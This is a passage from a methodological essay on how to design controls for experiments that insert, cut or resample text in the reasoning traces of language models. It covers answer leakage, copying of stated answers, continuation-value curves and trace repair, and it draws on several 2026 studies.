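In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested for this in five open-weight models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. The multiple-choice questions comprised 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 12,032 questions on 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Each model first wrote a full trace. The researchers cut it after every tenth of its length, put each piece back into the thinking section, closed the section and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They repeated the procedure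 with three replacements for the trace, each with the same number of tokens.

| Text in the thinking section, at full length | Change in accuracy compared with an empty section, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

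The ranges cover the five models and both sets of questions. Random tokens changed accuracy by at most about four points in either direction, so little of the traces' effect in these models comes from their length.

Random tokens are a harsh control, though, because a uniform draw from the vocabulary produces a jumble of word fragments, code and many scripts, unlike anything the model would write. The jumble might distract the model while also giving it more room to compute, and the two effects could cancel. A repeated phrase such as "Let me think." is gentler, and it raised accuracy in Gemini-2.5-Flash, but that was a different model with different questions. Testing both kinds of filler in the same model would show whether the choice of meaningless text matters.

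Length is a bigger concern when the inserted text is the model's only reasoning, as in this experiment. When the prefix is a single sentence and the model then writes a long trace of its own, a dozen extra tokens probably make little difference. The prefix may still change how long that trace is, so the trace length is worth recording.

### Text that looks like reasoning

A model might also do better because the inserted text prompts it to work step by step, whatever the steps are about. Inserting the trace for another question tests this, because the reasoning is coherent but about the wrong problem. For each question, Ballon and colleagues randomly chose another question whose trace was at least as long, then cut that trace to the same number of tokens as the original, keeping the beginning.

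This control raised scores by at most three points and in one case lowered them by 18.4 points, so the style of reasoning doesn't explain the gain from the original traces either. But a control that can lower scores this much is a bad baseline for measuring the size of an effect.

One possible source of the harm is that the borrowed trace discusses options A to D of a different question and may favour one of them. A model that carries that letter over will be right only by chance. The borrowed trace also differs from the model's own full trace in that it tends to lack a conclusion, because it is usually longer than the trace it replaces and the cut removes its ending. The model's own full trace normally includes one.

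The same idea works for short hints. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) took failed traces from eight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. They cut each trace 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and inserted one of three things:

- a hint written for that problem by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- a hint that the same model had written for an unrelated problem
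- a nudge to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check."

The experiment sampled eight continuations from each point, with and without the insertion. Unrelated hints gave little benefit and nudges a modest one, while relevant hints helped far more. The unrelated hints rule out the explanation that any informative-looking interruption would have rescued the trace, and the nudges rule out the explanation that the model only needed a prompt to recheck its reasoning. The nudges are much shorter than the hints, but the results for unrelated hints make it unlikely that length alone accounts for the gain.

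### The words in the prefix

Some words may help regardless of the sentence they are in. For example, a prefix about clock changes contains the word "clocks", which alone might make a model bring up daylight saving time.

Shuffling a trace keeps every word but destroys the reasoning. Ballon and colleagues found that shuffled traces raised accuracy by up to 10.8 points, more than random tokens or another question's trace did. They take this to mean that the words alone carry some of the signal. Part of that signal may be the answer itself, because a trace that settles on option C probably mentions C or its content more often than the other options, and shuffling doesn't change that count. Deleting the option letters and the wording of the options before shuffling would show how much of the 10.8 points comes from these mentions.

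For a single-sentence prefill, the better control is another sentence of equal length with different content. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of how reasoning models interpret everyday language. Listeners who hear "some students passed" usually conclude that not all did, although the sentence is strictly true even if all passed. Similarly, they usually take "tea or coffee" to mean not both. When allowed to think, most of the open models in the study adopted the strict reading more often for at least one of the two words, "some" and "or".

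To see whether the start of the trace was responsible, Kou and colleagues opened the thinking section with one fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. They compared it with two control sentences. The neutral one asked for careful, step-by-step reasoning, and the logic one asked the model to check what the words strictly entail. Their first neutral sentence had 16 tokens while the intent sentence had 26, so they stopped treating it as a matched control and wrote a new one. In the final version all three sentences have 26 tokens as the Qwen3 tokenizer counts them. (Other models split text differently, so sentences matched for one model may not be matched for another.)

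The figures show how often each model chose the everyday reading:

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, "some" | Qwen3-8B, "or" | Qwen3-32B, "some" | Qwen3-32B, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 29.5% | 37.4% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Thinking, nothing inserted | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Neutral sentence | 2.6% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Logic sentence | 9.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Intent sentence | 12.8% | 15.2% | 29.5% | 26.3% |

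The first column, for "some" in the smaller model, shows why a second control is useful. Its percentages correspond to 10 answers out of 78 with the intent sentence, 7 with the logic sentence and 2 with the neutral sentence. Compared with the neutral sentence alone, the intent sentence looks about five times as effective, but the logic sentence, which should have pushed the model the other way, did nearly as well. We therefore can't tell whether a sentence about intent helps or whether any sentence about interpretation does. In the other three columns, the intent sentence is well ahead of both controls.

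The neutral sentence is not fully neutral. Its request for careful reasoning might itself encourage a strict reading, and Qwen3-32B used the everyday reading slightly less often with it than with nothing inserted. It is hard to write an opening sentence that doesn't influence the reasoning after it, but averaging results over several neutral sentences would at least keep the result from depending on the quirks of one.

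The intent sentence may also work as an instruction. A model that reads "some" strictly may have taken the question as a logic exercise rather than overlooked the speaker's intention. If so, the sentence changed how the model interpreted the task. Matching the token count does not remove this confound, because the sentence still indicates which answer the experimenter wants.

### Prefixes that give the answer away

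Answer leakage is easy to spot when the prefix states the answer, but a prefix can also leak the answer without stating it, by containing everything the model needs to write it down. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a test for this.

Zhou and Li studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and another is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Reinforcement learning makes models more accurate at this game but reduces the variety of solutions they find. Zhou and Li wanted to know whether a trained model had lost the ability to carry out the other solutions or just no longer started them. This distinction resembles the one between retrieval errors and later errors.

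To find out, they supplied the start of a solution the model rarely chose, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. A program that lists every solution to a problem provided these openings. The obvious alternative was to cut prefixes from traces in which the model had succeeded, and the two methods give very different results for the fully trained model:

| Prefix | Share of continuations that succeed |
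|---|---|
| From the program: no opening | 1.8% |
| From the program: first number and operator | 21.2% |
| From the program: completed first calculation | 27.6% |
| From a successful trace: up to the first operator of the answer | 61.7% |
| From a successful trace: just past that operator | 99.9% |

In the first three rows, a continuation counts only if it solves the problem using the chosen opening.

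By the time a successful trace reaches the answer, the model has already worked out the solution in its reasoning and only has to copy it, so the last row does not show that the model can finish almost any solution once it has started. To detect this confound, Zhou and Li used a "predictability gate", which scores whether a prefix reveals the rest of the solution beyond the opening. Prefixes with only an opening passed on all 150 problems, with a median score of 0. Prefixes containing a full successful reasoning trace failed on all 150, with a median score of 1, even when the final expression was absent. Screening out particular words did not help, because the plan was spread through the text.

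The rows in the table also cover different problems, since only problems the model can solve have successful traces. A smaller comparison, run at a slightly earlier stage of training, removes this difference by using the same 29 problems for both prefixes. The model succeeded 1.7% of the time with just the numbers and the first operator, and 99.8% of the time with the reasoning from a successful trace.

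The gate doesn't measure how often a model would succeed by luck after being given the opening. Zhou and Li therefore calculated the fraction of all possible continuations of each opening that reach the target, which averaged 7.0%. The model's 21.2% is three times as high, so it was doing more than combining numbers at random. They also tried weaker cues after a failed attempt. The success rate was 1.5% with a general invitation to retry, 1.5% with the first number but no operator, 2.3% with a vague plan and 0.4% with a misleading plan, compared with 21.1% with a completed calculation. Together, these controls identify what helped more precisely than one comparison could. Wording still mattered somewhat, since success rates ranged from 26.9% to 35.0% across six versions of the opening with the same meaning, and results for a control prefix could easily vary as much.

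Counting only solutions that use the inserted opening makes the opening look more helpful than it was. Naming an opening makes the model use it more, so the share of solutions with that opening rises even if the model solves no more problems. If any valid solution counts, the success rate rises from 6.0% to 26.1%, but the same model succeeds in 28.5% of attempts with no inserted text. The text in which Zhou and Li embedded the openings, a restatement of the numbers and the target, seems to have lowered success considerably, and the opening roughly made up for it. In a second, publicly released model, the opening raised the share of solutions that used it from 10.4% to 18.8% but lowered overall success from 43.4% to 35.4%. The experiment is good evidence that the models can still carry out neglected solutions, but it would be poor evidence that missing openings caused their failures. It also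 shows why such experiments need a rerun with no prefix.

Hints in ordinary language are harder to check than arithmetic. Lee, Kang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve each problem and then write a hint. They told it not to include the final answer, any equivalent expression, or any intermediate result that would make the answer trivial to find. They searched the hints for the reference answer, which flagged four, and a manual check found that all four matches were coincidences. Three contained numbers from chemical names, and one repeated a rotation angle already in the problem.

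This screening is sensible but catches only the most obvious leaks. A search for "1/2" misses "half", and no search for the answer can find a plan that leads straight to it. The predictability gate detected such plans in the Countdown traces. The risk is greatest for mathematics, where the hints described the main strategy or the direction of the derivation. A stricter check would test whether a much weaker model can answer from the hint. If it gets most of the problems right with the hint but not without it, the hint probably supplies the step being tested.

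Researchers can also prevent leaks in advance. In the second half of their study, Lee, Kang and colleagues trained small models to ask a stronger model for missing knowledge. The stronger model saw only the small model's short question, and the software rejected questions that copied too much of the problem's wording. Because the stronger model hadn't seen the problem, it could not easily give away the answer. The same approach would work for forced prefixes. Someone who knows that the topic is clock changes, but not which cities or date the problem mentions, could write the fact about March without knowing that the answer is 4 p.m.

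Whether a prefix leaks also depends on the step under test. For example, "The gap is four hours this week" leaks the answer when the mapping is under test, but not when the addition is.

### Copying the last stated value

The prefix about the four-hour gap has another flaw. Noon plus four hours is 4 p.m., so a model that simply repeats the last number it read will also get the right answer. Changing the time in New York to 3 p.m. fixes this, because the correct answer is then 7 p.m. and a model that copies will answer 4.

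Copying can distort results badly. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrated this by re-examining tests that, like those of Lanham and colleagues, put mistakes into a chain of reasoning to see which steps matter. Garcia used solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set. These solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." The mistakes were simple, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a number raised by one.

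In the usual format, where each solution ends with a line stating the answer, putting mistakes into the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only that line and left all the reasoning in place, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The model had been copying the answer from the last line, which accounted for most of the apparent importance of the final steps.

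The 4-point difference doesn't show that the final steps are unimportant, because the model still had the question and the first two thirds of the solution, and could often finish from there. On a separate set of 60 artificial problems, whose solutions set up all the quantities at the start and never restate the answer, damage to the first third caused a 77-point drop. The effect of a mistake therefore depends on whether it damages information the model can't easily recover elsewhere.

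In another experiment, Garcia kept the correct reasoning and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 in about 1%. This effect is less of a concern for large models, but many prefix experiments use small ones. The solutions Garcia used also came from the test set rather than the models themselves, which may affect how strongly they influence a model's answer.

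In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, swapping the answer inside a trace turned between 39.9% and 63.6% of correct answers into wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model copied the inserted answer or was confused by it. If the new answers match the inserted one, the model copied it, but if they are scattered over other values, the contradiction probably disrupted its reasoning.

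Copying also complicates the results from Ballon and colleagues. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace. The model may have worked out the answer in that part, or it may have already written the answer down and only had to copy it. Their three replacement texts can't distinguish these explanations, because none preserves the reasoning while removing the stated conclusion. Garcia's deletion of the last line does both, at least when a trace states its answer in one place. Reasoning models often state an answer, check it and state it again, so an experimenter would have to find and remove every statement of it.

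Garcia recommends three checks before interpreting the effect of a damaged step. The first is to ask the question without any solution, since a model that can still answer has little need for the steps. The second is to record where the solution states its answer, and the third is to damage each part of the solution in turn, not just the part under suspicion. For a forced prefix, the last check would mean moving the supplied fact. If the fact works only when it comes right before the answer, copying is a likely explanation.

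### The form of the question

The way an experimenter collects the answer can also create differences. Qwen3-8B put its final answer in `\boxed{}` in about 27% of its traces. Ballon and colleagues found that this formatting made the model favour option A when it had to reply with a single letter, and its accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace. If a forced prefix uses this formatting and its control doesn't, their results would differ for reasons unrelated to their content.

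Closing the thinking section early also requires adding text. Qwen3's standard phrase for this refers to the user's limited time, which might encourage a hasty answer. Kou and colleagues compared it with a version that only closes the section. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,024 tokens, the everyday reading of "some" fell by 21.8 points with the phrase and 24.4 without it, so the phrase made little difference in this case. Ballon and colleagues also got similar results with and without it.

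Yes-or-no questions are riskier. Kou and colleagues found that thinking mostly made Magistral-Small more likely to say yes. With thinking, the model chose the everyday reading of "some" 9 points more often when that reading required a "yes", but 52.9 points less often when the question was reworded so that it required a "no". A prefix could have the same effect, especially if its tone is agreeable, and a control in a different tone would not cancel it. Asking the question both ways is a simple precaution.

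### Choosing between controls

| Confound | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | Random tokens or a repeated phrase of the same length | Strange text may distract the model, and a phrase may steer it |
| Reasoning-like style | A trace or hint for another question | It may suggest a wrong answer, and it may stop at a different stage |
| Specific words | The same tokens in random order, or a different sentence with the same token count | A model can reassemble a short fact, and no sentence is fully neutral |
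| Answer leakage | A predictability gate, a search for the answer, or a writer who hasn't seen the question | Searches miss paraphrases and plans, and a gate requires a decision about which steps the prefix may reveal |
| Copying the last value | Delete the stated answer, make it wrong, or choose a question where the two numbers differ | The model may rebuild a deleted answer, and a wrong one may confuse it |
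| A preference for one reply | Reverse the question or shuffle the options | Rewording can change what the question means |

No single control can match the forced prefix in everything except the missing ingredient, because the features depend on one another. A control that keeps the same words has to scramble their order, which destroys the style, while one that keeps the style has to be about something else, which changes the words. A text that preserved the words, the order and the length would be the forced prefix itself. A small edit comes closest, such as replacing "different dates" with "the same date", but it makes the statement false, which may make a wrong answer more likely. The crossed-cue control for first tokens has the same problem, since its wrong cue also changes answers.

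The size of an effect therefore depends on the control. In the study by Ballon and colleagues, traces generally look most valuable when compared with another question's trace, which did harm, and least valuable when compared with their own shuffled words, which helped a little. Both comparisons are valid, but the first includes the benefit of not being misled, and the second leaves out whatever the vocabulary contributes.

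It seems best to choose controls that test the rival explanations plausible for a particular prefix. For a one-sentence fact about clock changes, I expect length to matter little and hints in the wording to matter a lot, so a true sentence about clocks that doesn't bear on the date would be a more useful control than random tokens. An experimenter who runs several controls should report all of them. Subtracting only the highest control recovery rate will make the effect look somewhat too small, because the highest of several noisy rates tends to be partly luck.

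## Cutting, repairing and resampling a failed trace

An experimenter can use a failed trace as the prefix by cutting it at some point, discarding the rest and letting the model continue. If many continuations reach the right answer, the error was still avoidable at that point. If hardly any do, it was already hard to undo. Because the model continues from its own text and nobody has to write a fact for it, this test avoids most confounds of inserted wording. But it shows much less about what was missing than about when the error became hard to undo.

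### Drawing the curve

The continuation value of a prefix is the share of sampled continuations from it that end in the right answer. For one failed trace, the procedure is:

1. Split the trace into steps, for example at paragraph breaks.
2. For each $t$, keep the question and the first $t$ steps, and sample $K$ continuations.
3. Grade the final answers, with $Y^{(j)}=1$ if continuation $j$ is right, and compute $\hat V_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Y^{(j)}$.
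4. Plot $\hat V_t$ against $t$ and look for a drop.

Suppose a model answered 5 p.m. to the London question. The table lists its trace sentence by sentence, with invented numbers. In a real experiment, the true values would be unknown.

| Last sentence before the cut | True value | Right out of 8 | Right out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The question alone) | 60% | 5 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| "London is five hours ahead of New York." | 50% | 5 (63%) | 8 (50%) |
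| "I should check whether the clocks have changed." | 70% | 5 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| "Both countries put their clocks forward in March." | 40% | 4 (50%) | 6 (38%) |
| "So both have changed by now, and the gap is still five hours." | 5% | 1 (13%) | 1 (6%) |
| "Noon plus five hours is 5 p.m." | 1% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The largest drop, from 40% to 5%, comes when the model concludes that both countries have changed their clocks. Eight continuations per cut are too few to detect the smaller changes before it.

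The standard error of each estimate is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. For a true value of 50%, that is about 18 percentage points with 8 continuations and 12.5 with 16. The 35-point drop has a standard error of 13 points with 16 continuations and 19 points with 8, so chance could plausibly produce it with only 8. Chance is a more likely explanation still if the drop was picked as the largest of several. Even zero successes out of 8 are compatible with a true value as high as 31%, and zero out of 16 with one as high as 17%. Estimating a value near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 continuations.

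### Three types of failure

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied this procedure to 28,699 wrong traces from Qwen3-4B and 24,871 from Qwen3-8B, all on hard mathematics problems. They split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled 8 continuations, sometimes 16, at roughly every second step.

A continuation value can fall and then rise again, as it does early in the London trace. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best value that the trace still has ahead of it:

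$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

This quantity can only stay level or fall. The threshold step is the first step at which it is 10% or less, and it determines the type of failure. (The paper calls a failure with a threshold step partway through a "PIT".)

| Failure type | Best reachable value | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 10% or less from the start | 56% | 53% |
| PIT | Falls to 10% or less partway through | 39% | 38% |
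| Near miss | Stays above 10% throughout | 5% | 9% |

Near misses are mostly bad luck, and a plain rerun would correct many of them. It would also correct some PITs, since the model had a chance of success before the threshold step. Capability gaps are the natural candidates for a forced prefix, because the model rarely or never reached the right answer from any tested point in the trace.

If a model makes a retrieval error, such as failing to retrieve the fact that clocks change in the London question, its curve will be low from the beginning and have no drop, because the omission doesn't happen at any one sentence. A mapping error is more likely to cause a drop at a particular sentence. The curve can therefore suggest which failures to test by supplying the missing fact, but it can't replace that test.

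The classification is sensitive to the number of continuations. A prefix with one success counts as unrecoverable with 16 continuations (6%) but not with 8 (13%). In the London example, using 16 continuations instead of 8 moves the threshold step from the last sentence to the one before it. A prefix with a true value of 5% would be classified as recoverable 34% of the time with 8 continuations and 19% with 16. Subhnil and colleagues' second collection used half as many continuations per cut as the main one. The two collections shared 815 PITs, 84 of which had a different type in the main collection, usually capability gap.

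The token limits also differed, at about 16,000 for the original traces and 4,096 for each continuation. A model continuing from an early cut might have run out of tokens while on its way to the right answer. Some of the capability gaps are probably failures of this kind.

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the threshold step from the model's internal values instead. For Qwen3-4B, their best-tested design came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace. A search that repeatedly halves the interval containing the threshold step reached 80.4% and needed continuations from only 6.6 prefixes per trace, but the comparison is biased in its favor because it used the same estimates that had defined the threshold step.

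### When a late drop means too few tokens

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, drew continuation value curves for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. They cut failed traces at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they plot, the value is high at early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. They suggest that the drop may mark a branching point after which the model can hardly recover.

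The model may also have run out of tokens. The kept prefix and the continuation share one limit, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. A cut nine tenths of the way through a trace of that length leaves about 800 tokens for the continuation. On the 2024 competition, Qwen3-4B's attempts averaged about 7,700 tokens, so many probably stopped at the limit without an answer. A late drop in such a trace is real but doesn't show that the reasoning contains a mistake.

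Jeon and colleagues' results with longer limits support the same conclusion. They built a correction method that cuts a suspect trace at a learned position and adds an instruction there. It averaged 55.3% across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.1% for ordinary sampling. When they tripled the limit, ordinary sampling caught up with the method on both of the Qwen3 models they tested.

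They also compared two ways of delivering the instruction. Inserting text into the model's own reasoning barely changed the success rate, whether the text was "Wait", an unrelated word such as "turtle" or a request to try another method. The same text worked much better as a new user message. But a new message also ends the current stretch of thinking, and even an empty one helped. The best wording was "Resolve this concisely", which suits a model that is about to run out of tokens.

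The inline result is more useful for prefill tests. If a short, uninformative phrase hardly changes what the model does, it is a reasonable control for a forced prefix in the same position. The result is also consistent with the modest effect of nudges in the study by Lee, Kang and colleagues.

### Why the drop may not contain the mistake

The value before a step is the average of the values after every step the model might take next, weighted by how likely each one is:

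$$V(s_t) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid s_t)\, V(s_t, y)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix and $y$ is a possible next step. A drop therefore measures how much worse the step was than the model's typical next step from that prefix, but not whether the step was false.

If a model makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain point, the value is already low before the mistake and doesn't drop there. If a model usually catches a mistake later, the value drops only once the model has failed to catch it. In the London trace, "London is five hours ahead" is false on 20 March but lowers the value by only 10 points, because this model often goes on to check the clocks. "Both countries put their clocks forward in March" lowers it by 30 points even though it is true, because it can lead the model to conclude that both have already done so.

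If a failed trace starts with some chance of success, its value must drop somewhere, because the value is zero once the model commits to a wrong answer. That drop might only reflect an unlucky choice between two sensible approaches.

Checking reasoning step by step has a similar problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistaken step can look fine given everything before it and cause a visible conflict only later. A checker that works forward and blames the first step it rejects may therefore blame a consequence of the mistake. They also prove that judging each step only by what comes before it cannot always reveal where the conflict first becomes detectable.

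Sometimes the value drops at the mistake itself. Subhnil and colleagues give the example of a trace that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and carries it through to the end. The value is high before the error and near zero after it.

### Early wrong commitments

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) first read the trace to find the mistake, then resampled to see how much it mattered. They define a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, that restricts later reasoning and that the model rarely revises. In one geometry problem, a model assumed that four points lay on a circle, ran into a contradiction and decided that the problem must be flawed.

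A language model judge read 484 wrong traces from four models and found a trap in 89% of them. The share ranged from 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 80% for gpt-oss-120b. Two people checked 100 of the judge's annotations and agreed with 93%.

The 89% measures how often a judge can point to such a commitment, not how often the commitment caused the failure. The judge saw the correct answer, and its instructions asked for exactly one trap, although it could report none. When Chen and colleagues prepared training data from a larger set, the judge also found an uncorrected trap in 406 traces that ended in the right answer, about 9% of the usable records. They removed these traces as inconsistent.

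The resampling test compared three places to cut a failed trace. The figures are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Model | Just before the predicted trap | After it, where the model rechecks its work | At a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

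Removing the trap helped in all three models, but more than 80% of the continuations still failed. The comparison also does not include restarts from the question alone. Since 44% of the traps are in the first fifth of the trace, cutting before one often means starting almost from scratch, which may explain the benefit.

Another experiment suggests that the exact position of the cut matters only a little. With every trace cut a quarter of the way through, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 54.1% on four benchmarks. It averaged 56.4% with the full method, which predicts where to cut and how strongly to intervene. For gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 72.6% and 73.9%.

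The traps come much earlier than the threshold steps that Subhnil and colleagues found, whose median position was 70% of the way through the trace for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B. The studies used different models and problems, so the positions aren't strictly comparable. The 4,096-token limit may also have caused some early threshold steps to be classified as capability gaps, leaving mostly late ones. Still, we would expect this difference if models often make a mistake early and keep some chance of recovering for a long time afterwards.

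### Repairing the trace

If a mistake in the trace caused the wrong answer, repairing it should help. Bao and Carpuat tested this with the translation errors described earlier. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to translate a phrase about a chick's down into Spanish and chose "plumilla", a pen nib, instead of "plumón", meaning down feathers. They tried repairs of increasing strength:

| Repair | What they did to the trace | Flagged errors resolved, Qwen3-8B | Translation quality |
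|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Put words such as "I'm not sure, but" before the error | Under 7% | Little change |
| Removal | Deleted the error | Under 7% | Little change |
| Re-reasoning | Deleted the error and had the model rewrite the rest | 50–63% | Usually fell |
| Hindsight | Replaced the trace with one that the model wrote with the reference translation in view | 72–84% | Improved most consistently |

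Re-reasoning lowered translation quality by as much as 0.16 on COMET, an automatic score that usually runs from 0 to 1. The largest drop was in translations into Japanese. The flagged error disappeared, but the new reasoning seems to have introduced others. Checking only whether the original error was gone would not have revealed this.

The small edits had little effect for different reasons in different languages. In Spanish, many of the flagged errors weren't real, so there was often nothing to repair. In Urdu, nearly all the flagged errors were real, yet hedging and removal resolved under 1%. The rest of the trace may have repeated the faulty choice, or Qwen3-8B might have made the same choice without the trace. The same two edits resolved 41–60% of Ministral-3-8B's errors, so the result doesn't hold for all small reasoning models.

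The hindsight result is weak evidence about the cause. A trace written to justify the reference translation probably contains much of that translation, so it may succeed only because it leaks the answer. The same problem affects another repair, in which Bao and Carpuat supplied hints that matched source phrases with their reference translations.

Bao and Carpuat put the edited trace into the user's message, switched off the model's thinking and told it to use the trace, so none of these repairs was a true prefill. A model may treat reasoning that arrives this way differently from reasoning in its own turn. Re-reasoning also lacks a control that removes a sound sentence and regenerates the rest. Since a fresh trace will often avoid a particular error by chance, some of the 50–63% is probably unrelated to removing the error.

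### Resampling one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's importance by having the model write something else in its place. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

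For a sentence $S_i$, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it, in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$, and 100 from just after it. Often the model writes nearly the same sentence again, which shows little about whether the sentence mattered. They therefore kept only the continuations in which $T_i$ differed clearly in meaning, according to a separate model that measures how similar two sentences are. The importance of the sentence is

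$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A'$ is the final answer with the replacement sentence and $A$ is the answer with the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ.

Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Retrieval errors could still be common. If a sentence with a formula is removed, the model may recall the formula a few lines later, so removing the sentence has little effect. And, as with AttriCoT, a fact the model never recalls gets no score. The results also come from only ten problems, all mathematical.

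This measure has an advantage over deleting a sentence or correcting it by hand, because the model might have written the replacement itself. But the measure has no sign, so a sentence that makes a right answer more likely can score as high as one that makes it less likely. To diagnose an error, the experimenter also needs the share of right answers among continuations sampled from just before and just after the sentence, which Bogdan and colleagues also plot. The filter may also leave few continuations for very predictable sentences, and the divergence between two small samples tends to be above zero even if the sentence has no effect.

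Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with an internal measurement, in which they blocked the model's attention to one sentence and recorded how its predictions for later sentences changed. The two measures agreed only loosely across pairs of sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

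Bogdan and colleagues also tried a test that used less compute, in which they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. In this test, calculations appeared to matter most and plans much less. A plan can't help if the model has no room to carry it out, but a calculation may already have put all or part of the answer in the text.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared the two tests on the same prefixes. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they kept the first 10% of a trace by Qwen3-32B. To force an answer, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening answer box. For the free test, they sampled eight continuations of the prefix. At least six of the eight were right on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was right on 34%. On 208 problems, the free test succeeded and the forced one failed.

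One of these problems was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations gave −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another was to find the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, where $f(x)=2^x$. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is $f(f(1))$, a value from partway through the calculation. An experimenter who used only forced answers would have mistaken these prefixes for the beginnings of failures.

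Wang and Zhu's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that models know the answer before they can say it. A model that continues from the first tenth of a trace still has nearly all the reasoning ahead of it, so it may succeed because it can solve the problem whatever the prefix contains. gpt-oss-120b got 96% of the problems right in ordinary attempts and had a 92% success rate when continuing from a 10% prefix, so the prefix gave no visible advantage. Replacing 30% of the prefix tokens with random ones lowered success by only 2.8 points, which is just as consistent with the model hardly needing the prefix as with Wang and Zhu's explanation that the answer is deeply embedded. Subtracting the continuation value of the question alone would show what the prefix added.

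Their estimates are also less precise than they report. They write that eight samples put the estimate within 25 percentage points of the true value with a probability of at least 91%, but the inequality they cite guarantees only 26%. The exact probability is usually much higher than 26%, but it can still be below 91%. For a true value of 40%, it is about 84%.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with traces from other models. Three stronger models wrote the traces, and four weaker ones received them in ten cumulative portions. The researchers either closed the reasoning section, so that the receiver had to answer, or left it open for the receiver to continue. They recorded the first portion at which the receiver was right, using only problems that the stronger model had solved and the receiver solved at least once.

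On AIME problems, 94.5% of these first successes under forced answering came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the text. With free continuation, 88% came before that point. The forced test therefore mostly detected whether the receiver could copy an answer. In the free test, the receiver could work out the rest of the solution.

The 88% overstates how much the unfinished traces helped, because some receivers could solve up to 46% of the AIME problems without help. Recording the first success can also count lucky early answers, since the receiver gets a new chance with each portion.

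The pattern depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that relies heavily on knowledge, 64% of first successes under forced answering came before the trace had stated the answer, partly because the receivers could often choose the right option themselves. On logic puzzles with many blanks to fill in, receivers needed an average of 83% of the solution before they first succeeded under forced answering, but only 38% when they could continue.

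The same distinction applies to the steep late rise in accuracy that Ballon and colleagues found. They forced an answer at each cut, so the rise shows when the text was sufficient for an immediate answer. Even at a much earlier cut, the model could have been likely to reach the right answer if allowed to continue reasoning.

In the London example, a model forced to answer after "I should check whether the clocks have changed" would probably say 5 p.m., because the only time difference mentioned so far is five hours. Yet 70% of its free continuations from that point are correct. An experimenter who wants to know when the error became hard to undo should therefore let the model continue. Forcing an answer is more useful for checking whether a prefix already reveals the answer.

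## How models treat text they did not write

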